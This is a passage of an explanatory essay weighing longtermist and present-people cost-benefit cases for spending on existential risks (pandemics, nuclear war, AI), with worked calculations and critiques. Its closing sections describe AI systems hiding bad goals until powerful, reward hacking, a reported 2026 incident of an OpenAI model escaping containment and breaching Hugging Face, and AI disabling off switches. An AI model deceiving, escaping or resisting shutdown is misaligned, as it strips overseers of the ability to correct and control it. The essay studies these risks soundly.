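The original calculation assumes that if a pandemic doesn't end humanity this century, nothing else will for more than a million years. Thorstad instead includes background risk, the existential risk from all other sources. Suppose the total risk is 20% in every century, including 2 percentage points from pathogens. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century, so the expected future is 10^12 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) life-years. The series adds up to four, so humanity can expect four more centuries, compared with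 ten thousand in Thorstad's version of the original model.

If the $250 billion lowered the biological risk by 1% in every future century, the total risk would fall from 20% to 19.98% a century. If *b* is the biological risk and *r* is the total, the gain is 10^12 × 0.01*b*/(*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)), or about 5 billion life-years, at a cost of $50 each.

Few health systems built today will protect anyone in the year 5000. If the cut in extinction risk lasts only one century, it raises humanity's chance of surviving that century by 0.02 percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries of human life, counting the present one and an expected four more. The gain is therefore 0.0002 × 5 × 10^12, or 1 billion life-years, at $250 each. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their $250 billion as the price of one century's protection, so $250 per life-year fits their project better than the $50 calculated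 for a permanent cut. It is 2,000 times the original price and two and a half times the global health benchmark.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated *N* in two other ways. They based one estimate on the risk of accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens, and extrapolated the other from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. The table shows the lowest cost per life-year for each method, in dollars. The two right-hand columns use a total risk of 20% a century.

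| Basis of the estimate | Catastrophes per century | Original | Cut lasts in all centuries | Cut lasts one century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.02 | 0.125 | 50 | 250 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00008 | 31 | 12,500 | 60,000 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.00014 | 18 | 7,100 | 35,000 |

At the low end of the survey estimate, 0.0005 catastrophes a century, the price rises from $5 to $2,000 and then to $10,000. Thorstad gives the last two figures as $200 and $1,000, apparently because his tables have 0.005 instead of the original 0.0005, an error that favours his opponents.

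Thorstad also objects, in a footnote, that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the number of catastrophes and the size of the future separately and then multiply them, even though a world with many catastrophes is also likely to have a short future. His point can be illustrated with two equally likely worlds. In one, the biological risk is 4% a century and 10^13 life-years lie ahead. In the other, the risk is zero and 2 × 10^16 life-years lie ahead. Multiplying the average risk by the average future gives an expected loss of about 2 × 10^14 life-years. But only the dangerous world can suffer the loss, so the correct figure is half of 4% of 10^13, or 2 × 10^11, which is a thousand times smaller. Ord found this objection more interesting than the three in the title and wished Thorstad had developed it.

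Ord does not accept the 20% risk that Thorstad applies to every later century. He agrees that if risk did stay that high, the value of preventing a catastrophe now would drop from "overwhelming" to merely "large". But he considers it more contentious to assume that risk stays high than to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species. He adds that uncertainty raises the average, since a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus is worth 1.25 million years in expectation, more than the million years in Thorstad's version of the model. A commenter in the same thread asked Ord why continued high risk would be the more contentious assumption, and suggested that the whole disagreement depends on the answer.

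### How many people will there be?

In all these calculations, the population stays in the billions for as long as humanity survives. Longtermists usually reach such totals by estimating how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support. Demographers instead estimate how many children people are likely to have, and most expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Women had more than five children on average in 1965, compared with about 2.3 in the United Nations figures that Thorstad uses. In most developed countries, the average has been too low for decades to keep the population steady.

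Thorstad relies on a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the worldwide average settles at 1.66 children per woman, making each generation about 83% as large as the one before. Even if this continued forever, all the generations together would be only about six times as large as the first. Geruso and Spears estimate that 20 to 30 billion people are yet to be born, assuming that no catastrophe ever happens. With 30 billion future people, Bostrom's cut in extinction risk would save 300 of them.

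The decline in birth rates could reverse. Religious groups with large families may become the majority, or machines may take over so much childcare that people want more children. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in the most fertile groups too, and that children often don't inherit their parents' views about family size. Birth rates also fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours made raising children easier.

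These replies make a reversal doubtful over the next century or two, but they are much weaker evidence about the next million years. Ord thinks the number of people a place can support is a better guide over that span than extrapolating current trends. He would add permanent population collapse to the list of possible futures, but he says it would hardly change the average. If there is a 90% chance of collapse and a 10% chance of 10^16 lives, the expected total is still 10^15.

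If the demographers Thorstad cites are right, longtermists also have to reconsider their priorities. Raising the number of future births could do far more good than preventing the extinction of a dwindling population. The value of preventing wars and famines that would shrink the population could be within a factor of 10 to 100 of the value of preventing extinction.

Thorstad tests a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which people start to settle the stars in a thousand years, which might seem to make birth rates on Earth irrelevant. Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One provides 10,000 years of healthy life now, and the other makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next millennium. If settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, spending on survival does more good as long as the extinction risk stays below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad objects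 that settlers would have little reason to leave a new planet until it filled up. He assumes that this takes a thousand years and that the next star is five light-years away, which reduces the speed to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The risk then has to be below about 0.145% a century for spending on survival to do more good. If the risk were 1.3% at this slower speed, spending on present health would do 500 times as much good as spending on survival.

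### Why greater danger can weaken the case

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that reducing the danger humanity faces is often less valuable when that danger is greater, although most people assume the opposite.

Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and suppose that the risk *r* is the same in every century. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which comes to 4 centuries of life at a risk of 20% and 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1%. Now suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on the risk. Halving a 20% risk has the same value as halving a 2% risk, because it adds ten times as much to the chance of survival, but survival is worth only a tenth as much when later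 centuries are that dangerous. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century of life.

If a project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth more when the risk is low. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05*v*, and lowering it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5*v*. But removing a percentage point may be harder when the risk is already low.

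The gap widens if centuries grow more valuable over time. Suppose a century's value rises with the square of its number, so that the hundredth century from now is worth 10,000 times as much as the first. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 if it is 0.2%.

Arguing that humanity is in grave danger may therefore weaken the case for putting existential threats first, unless the danger is going to pass. Ord broadly agrees and says he made the same point in *The Precipice*.

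### The time of perils

Ord and other pessimists believe the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations might go through such a period, gaining the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it.

Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and then drops. Let *S* be the expected value of the future for a civilisation that has reached safety. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth:

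*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*

The part before the plus sign never exceeds one century of life, so if the project has enormous value, nearly all of it comes from the part that contains *S*. That part shrinks quickly as *N* grows, because humanity has to survive every dangerous century before it reaches the safe ones. Thorstad's results below are in centuries of human life. They assume a 10% cut in this century's risk and a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

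| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they spend, so their money is better used to enjoy the time they have left.

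For the pandemic project, the same formula lowers the cost of a life-year from $250 to about $1.60, assuming the survey's 2% biological risk and two centuries at a total risk of 20%, then 0.1% a century after that. Even if the perils lasted twenty centuries, a life-year would cost about $65, still less than the global health benchmark. But under the risk estimate based on pathogen research, it costs about $390 even with only two dangerous centuries, so the hypothesis does not make the project cost-effective on every estimate of the risk.

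Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists think it is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, which Ord describes as growing in virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this hope is too vague to support a drop in risk of several orders of magnitude. Several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a government uniting all nations would care about the safety of at most twenty times as many people as one of theirs does. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

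Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a society that spends its money well will put more and more of it into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger there comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could steer one towards it. And real governments may spend far less on safety than the model recommends, because each country pays for its own efforts while the benefits go to everyone, including people not yet born.

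The risk would also have to stay low. If one generation runs a 10% risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run none to bring the average down to one in a million. Ord praised this part of Thorstad's paper and agrees that lasting safety will not be easy. He has proposed a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget.

*High risk, low reward* leaves out one of the main routes to safety that pessimists propose, in which advanced AI ends the perils, for example by letting a single authority manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too complicated for one paper. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, thinks the omission seriously weakens Thorstad's argument. Rendall also expects some space settlements to cut themselves off to escape hostile AI, engineered diseases and dangerous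 ideologies. Only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. A commenter replied that an AI able to exterminate people on Earth could probably reach fragile colonies elsewhere in the solar system too, and that settlements around other stars are so far off that humanity may not live to build them.

A later rebuttal, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), tries to defend the case without showing that the perils will end. It supposes that near-perfect safety has only a 10% chance of being possible, and that humanity, after escaping one catastrophe, has only a 10% chance of avoiding all the others until it reaches that safety. The value of preventing the catastrophe then falls by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 people, as on Bostrom's larger estimates. The post answers the demographic objection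 in the same way.

On Bostrom's smallest estimate, the 10^−8 cut in risk would still be worth a million lives after the same discount. The pandemic project can meet Thorstad's benchmark even if the chance of safety is well below 10%. If a donor assigns a 1% probability to the two-century version of the time of perils and 99% to a risk that stays at 20% forever, averaging the life-years saved in the two cases gives a cost of about $96 per life-year, just below the benchmark.

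Thorstad can defeat the survey-based case for the pandemic project only if he gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability below about 1%, makes a much lower estimate of the biological risk, or finds a reason to ignore small chances of a vast future. His opponents need at least some futures that deserve weight in which the perils are short, the later risk is very low and the population is large. They must also let those futures dominate the decision even if they are improbable. Ord suggests that critics should concentrate on this last step. He thinks the longtermist estimates are roughly right as averages, but that much of each average may come from a few extreme possibilities, and that we might have good reason not to choose by such averages.

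## The case that counts only people alive today

Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still think that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. Even a small chance of everyone dying means millions of expected deaths. Officials already use cost-benefit analysis as a standard way to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. They express a policy's costs and benefits in money and check which is larger.

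To do this they need a price for reducing the risk of death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from surveys, from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and from what people spend on safety products like smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

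A programme that cut by 0.1 percentage points the chance that all 340 million people in the United States will die would save 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, it would be worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per person, without counting any future generations.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. When they wrote the chapter, Shulman was an adviser to the foundation Open Philanthropy and Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford. They first posted it online in 2023 and have since updated it.

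They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take their main probabilities from Ord. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the same period at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five out of nine people, an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

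Ord's 10% for AI covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including those that would leave most people alive but powerless, so counting it all as deaths may overstate the toll. On the other hand, the sum leaves out pandemics that would kill 5 billion people without ending civilisation. Shulman and Thornley also concede that the worst danger from AI and pathogens may be more than a decade away.

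Most of the money in their proposed package would go to biosecurity. They double a five-year, $88.2 billion pandemic plan from President Biden's 2023 budget, which covers protective equipment and prototype vaccines, so that it lasts a decade. They add about $122 billion for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and sewage for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk, for example by taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. The total is about $320 billion, but they assume $400 billion to be safe.

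They expect the package to lower the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to picture a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim, without deriving the number, that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand.

A cut of that size saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest official value, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost immediately and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share is worth $517 billion.

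Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. The table shows how much the result improves with that figure and with less cautious values for the other inputs.

| Cut in risk (percentage points) | Value of a statistical life | Yearly discount | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
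| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

The chapter's second argument for the biological measures doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad happen about once a century, a risk of 1% a year. Lowering that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. This is probably the most secure part of the chapter, but it treats pandemics as an ordinary public health problem, so it does little to show that unlikely threats deserve priority over near-term concerns.

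Ord raised two difficulties when he commented on the 2023 version. The first is that governments should judge each extra dollar separately, because a package that passes on average may contain parts that fail. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in the calculation but gets about 3% of the money, so the AI work could be a bargain while the sewage monitoring is too expensive, or the reverse. The second is that the case is much weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people and, by Ord's estimate, values a statistical life at about a fifth as much. The same package would therefore be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain, and would fail even in the most favourable row of the table. Thornley replied that several countries could share the cost, although Ord noted that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

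### Does the longtermist argument ask for too much?

Shulman and Thornley think one well-known longtermist argument "overshoots". The argument appeals to the enormous number of good lives the future could hold. A government that accepted it would spend more on preventing catastrophes, but would also have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk.

Bostrom valued a tiny cut in extinction risk at 100 million lives. At $10 million a life, governments should be willing to pay $1 quadrillion for it, several times what the world produces in a year. If only people alive today count, the same cut is worth $800 million.

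Shulman and Thornley write that a strong longtermist government might, for example, pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting spending on pensions, medical care and parks. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, because no democratic government could adopt it and stay in power.

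Ord disagrees that longtermists are committed to anything like this. A person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still accept limits on the sacrifices a government may force on people. Most of us already accept such limits while believing that people matter equally wherever they were born. Others may think extinction is especially bad because it would break a partnership between generations that goes back thousands of years, a view that doesn't involve multiplying by the number of future lives. Ord's proposals are modest. In *The Precipice* he suggested raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of 1% of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term target.

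Thornley accepted that these versions avoid the problem, but said a government can't use them to decide when to stop. The idea of a partnership between generations doesn't help an official decide whether a given cut in risk is worth $1 billion. Ord's limits on sacrifice are plausible, and they keep longtermism from requiring the underground colonies. However, they are harder to reconcile with Greaves and MacAskill's claim that ordinary permissions carry less weight as the stakes rise. Ord says he does not endorse strong longtermism.

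### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what a society should spend if it cares only about its present members and expects AI to be developed anyway. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces) in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

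In the model, a typical person divides each year's income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Spending on safety makes survival more likely but leaves less to consume, and each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Let *δ* be the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* the share of it that money could ever remove, and *ξ* the share of that removable part that a full year's GDP would eliminate. If people spend *n* years' worth of GDP over the decade, the risk that remains is:

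(1 − *φ*) × *δ* + *φ* × *δ* × (1 − *ξ*)^*n*

Jones's baseline sets *δ* at 1% and both *φ* and *ξ* at a half. Half of the risk therefore cannot be removed, and spending a year's entire GDP would remove half of the rest. The table gives his results when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP each year) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
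| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the rest, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

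The baseline result looks too high by Jones's own standard, though. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That is about $40 million per expected life saved, in a model that values a life at $10 million. The model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. If both cover ten years, the same inputs give a best spending level of zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only once the risk passes about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the lower of the median answers that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the best level is about 8% of GDP a year.

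This correction weakens the headline figures, but it doesn't show that a society facing a 1% risk should do nothing, because the result also depends on *ξ*, which Jones had to guess. In his baseline, the first $310 billion lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by at least 0.1 points. That would make their spending more than 20 times as effective per dollar, although it would also reduce nuclear and biological risks. Nobody has measured either effect, but if the first safety projects are anywhere near as effective as Shulman and Thornley expect, they are worth funding even at a 1% risk.

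The model also assumes that spending never makes the danger worse. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) objected that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it. In a published response, *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) calls Jones's central conclusion "incontrovertible", but notes that he doesn't specify who would do the spending. One natural answer is that each national government would spend for its own citizens. But every country would benefit from the others' efforts, so each would be tempted to let the others pay.

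### A heavier burden on the probabilities

If future generations aren't counted, the argument depends far more on how likely the catastrophe is. Bostrom's total is so large that his conclusion can hold even if the total is divided by 100, but Shulman and Thornley's benefits are too small for that. If the risk is a tenth of their estimate and the package removes the same fraction of it, every benefit in their table falls by a factor of ten. The cautious case then returns 16 cents per dollar spent, and the most favourable one returns $2. If the risk is a hundredth of their estimate, even the most favourable case returns less than it costs.

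The package also has to compete with other ways of saving people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so their package would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. With the larger cut in risk, the cost falls to $16,000 each. Both figures are far below the millions of dollars that American regulators will pay to save a life. But a donor who cares equally about people everywhere can save a life with malaria nets for about $4,000, on the estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use.

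Individual parts of the package could still be more cost-effective than the nets. The $10 billion for AI would be if it lowered the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points, which is about a twentieth of the AI risk that Ord's figures imply for a decade. A donor who thinks AI safety work is that effective can put it ahead of malaria without counting people not yet born. A donor who thinks the AI risk is only a tenth as large would have to believe that the same money could remove about half of it.

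Counting only people alive today can even favour taking risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone instead, building it at once raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

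In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research lowers the danger, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. Someone who also counts future generations might accept a much longer delay for a small gain in safety. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethics. The 97% limit also assumes extraordinary medical advances.

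In economists' models, how much risk from AI people would accept depends heavily on how much they value extra wealth. Jones (2025) summarises an earlier model of his in which AI brings rapid growth but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Under one common assumption about the value of extra consumption, people would accept a 33% risk. If they value extra consumption less, the limit falls to 2% or lower, but it rises again to about 25% if AI also halves death rates. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reports that a typical person in their model would pay a lot for safety and in some cases would prefer that nobody build such AI at all. Counting only people alive today therefore supports safety spending more consistently than it supports slowing AI down.

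### Why many advocates prefer it

Despite these limits, many people who worry about existential risk would rather make this case, especially in public. It works even for someone with a person-affecting view, who sees no loss if future people never exist. It also relies on cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use. American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and supporters are asking officials to do the same for existential risks, which have been neglected.

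Shulman and Thornley add that longtermists would lose little by settling for it, because many of the projects that do most to prevent extinction also save present lives cheaply, and each further project tends to achieve less than the ones before it. In their invented example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and the observatory would halve the second. Either one alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only a further quarter of a point.

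This case would still not justify some projects, such as a refuge where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild, because they would do almost nothing for the average citizen. Shulman and Thornley would let governments build refuges to the extent that citizens want to pay for them out of concern for the future. If each American paid $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. They also want longtermists to commit to this limit in politics, so that other people needn't fear that longtermists in power would sacrifice the present generation.

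Ord was less sure that the approach would persuade anyone outside the civil service. He wrote that cost-benefit analysis bores many voters and repels others, and that people often admire leaders who appeal to their ideals. He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule, which Thornley also accepted. Under this rule, longtermists should campaign only for policies that pass the cost-benefit test, but may argue for them in whatever moral terms people find convincing.

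## Why advanced AI and engineered pathogens are singled out

AI and engineered pathogens account for most of the risk in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. Asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions add little to such estimates, even though they have helped cause mass extinctions. The main reason is that humans have survived natural dangers for a very long time.

### What long survival shows

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time humans have survived to estimate limits on the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes have the same chance *μ* of wiping us out every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long,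 so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too, or less than about 0.1% a century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers this second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

The method needs no list of natural dangers, so it also covers dangers that nobody has discovered. Survivorship bias could distort the estimate, since a species that died out early could never make one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply with an example. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, while science typically takes a million years to develop. The few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, and they would look back on about 1,000 years of survival instead of our 200,000. Our long history would be misleading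 only if science could almost never appear early, which they find implausible. Their limits also fit the fossil record, in which mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

Tallinn, the Open Philanthropy Project and the European Research Council helped fund this research, according to Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's *Author Correction* (2019). The result suits a funder who prefers to work on technology, but the calculation is simple enough for anyone to check.

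The argument from humanity's long survival covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. Modern conditions can make a natural danger worse, for instance if air travel spreads a new disease or a government mistakes a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), cites a related warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that our civilisation is fragile in ways that early human life was not.

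The same method gives almost no reassurance about new dangers. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons. By the one-in-ten standard, that rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 2.8%, and at 2.8% we would have a 94% chance of dying out within a century. AI systems that act on their own have existed for only a few years. Bostrom includes advanced biotechnology, machine intelligence and molecular nanotechnology among the "threats we have no track record of surviving".

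AI and engineered pathogens stand out because they are new and because researchers can at least sketch how they might reach nearly everyone. A missing track record is not itself evidence of danger, since railways, antibiotics and plastics were all new once and none came close to ending humanity. Anyone who ranks a new technology above asteroids also has to describe a believable way it could kill or permanently disempower everyone. This is why nuclear war and climate change usually rank lower as extinction risks, even though both are recent and could kill enormous numbers of people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and they report that some prominent longtermists think the same of climate change.

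### Where market correction fails

Tallinn argues that markets may fail to steer very powerful or military technology, which is a reason to expect trouble from such technology in particular. In his interview with Edge, he calls market feedback the "only reason" that technology looks good. He also says that engineers normally make progress by building a version, seeing what is wrong with it and building a better one. Like market feedback, this process works only if people survive the failures. Bostrom had already warned in 2002 that an existential disaster would leave no second try.

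"Only" is too strong, because cigarettes and leaded petrol sold well for decades while they harmed people, and governments had to step in where buyers did not. But regulators and courts also tend to act after something has gone wrong, so Tallinn's point applies to them as well. He told Edge that it was too early to know what could replace the market in this role, and asked for more research.

The argument fits engineered pathogens easily, because a biological weapon has no ordinary customers. Leading states have run large biological weapons programmes in secret. AI is a harder case, since companies build it to sell. Buyers reward an assistant that follows instructions and abandon one that embarrasses them. However, they can reward only the behaviour they see, so a system that behaved well until it had enough power to do otherwise would sell as well as a safe one.

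Tallinn said in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that engineers build in a margin of error, so that parts of a system can fail before the whole system does. He wants a much larger margin before anyone releases an advanced AI, because AI is mostly a tool today but may become very hard to control.

### From capable machines to lost control

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two routes from AI to extinction. People might use AI to do harm, for example by making weapons. Or a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, might escape human control. Most of the literature is about misaligned AI.

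One standard version of the argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out its six premises, all about the period up to 2070. The first two are that people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a price they can afford, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The last three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe.

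Tallinn points out that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, not their speed or strength, and that a smarter machine could put us in the position gorillas are in today. He follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell in arguing that a very capable system could be disastrous without any hostility if it steers the world towards something we don't quite want. Many versions of the argument add Good's intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design.

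Some critics deny that anyone can build such machines. That objection has weakened as AI systems have overtaken people on one test after another, but a system that scores well may still be unable to run factories or win over officials. The comparison with gorillas also leaves out that humans came to dominate over thousands of years, through language, tools and the cooperation of millions. A lone human, however clever, would have had little chance against a gorilla. Thorstad has argued elsewhere against the intelligence explosion, but Carlsmith's premises don't require one. Systems that improved gradually could still become dangerous if people gave them more and more control.

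The next step in the argument is that people can't reliably give such a system the right goals, or check that they have. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. This is reward mis-specification, where the reward differs from what the designers wanted. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to seek the keys themselves. It collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. People may fail to notice such errors in an advanced system, because its inner workings are hard to interpret and a system with bad goals would have a reason to hide them.

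Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but he doubts that they will be misaligned enough to threaten humanity. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to our losing control, or so much weight to something else that it would accept our losing control to get it. He notes that the best-known examples of misalignment come from very simple agents, whereas language models understand a great deal about morality. Adapting an example of Russell's, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

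The test shows that the model understood what people want, but a model can understand a value without acting on it. A deceptive system would also refuse, so the refusal doesn't show whether people could detect bad goals. A chatbot's reply to an imaginary case is also weak evidence of what an agent will do with real tools. In July 2026, the month after Thorstad posted his paper, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). OpenAI's investigation found that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The breach makes it harder to dismiss bad behaviour by AI as a problem of toy systems, although breaking into one company's computers is very far from seeking control over humanity.

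### Would most AI systems want power?

Thorstad most directly attacks the claim that a wide range of AI systems would seek power, whatever their final goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A machine can't fetch coffee or cure cancer if someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. More money, computing power and intelligence would also help with most goals. Tallinn told Edge in 2015 that a system able to model its makers would have reasons to disable its off switch. He wanted research on corrigibility, which means building systems that people can still correct.

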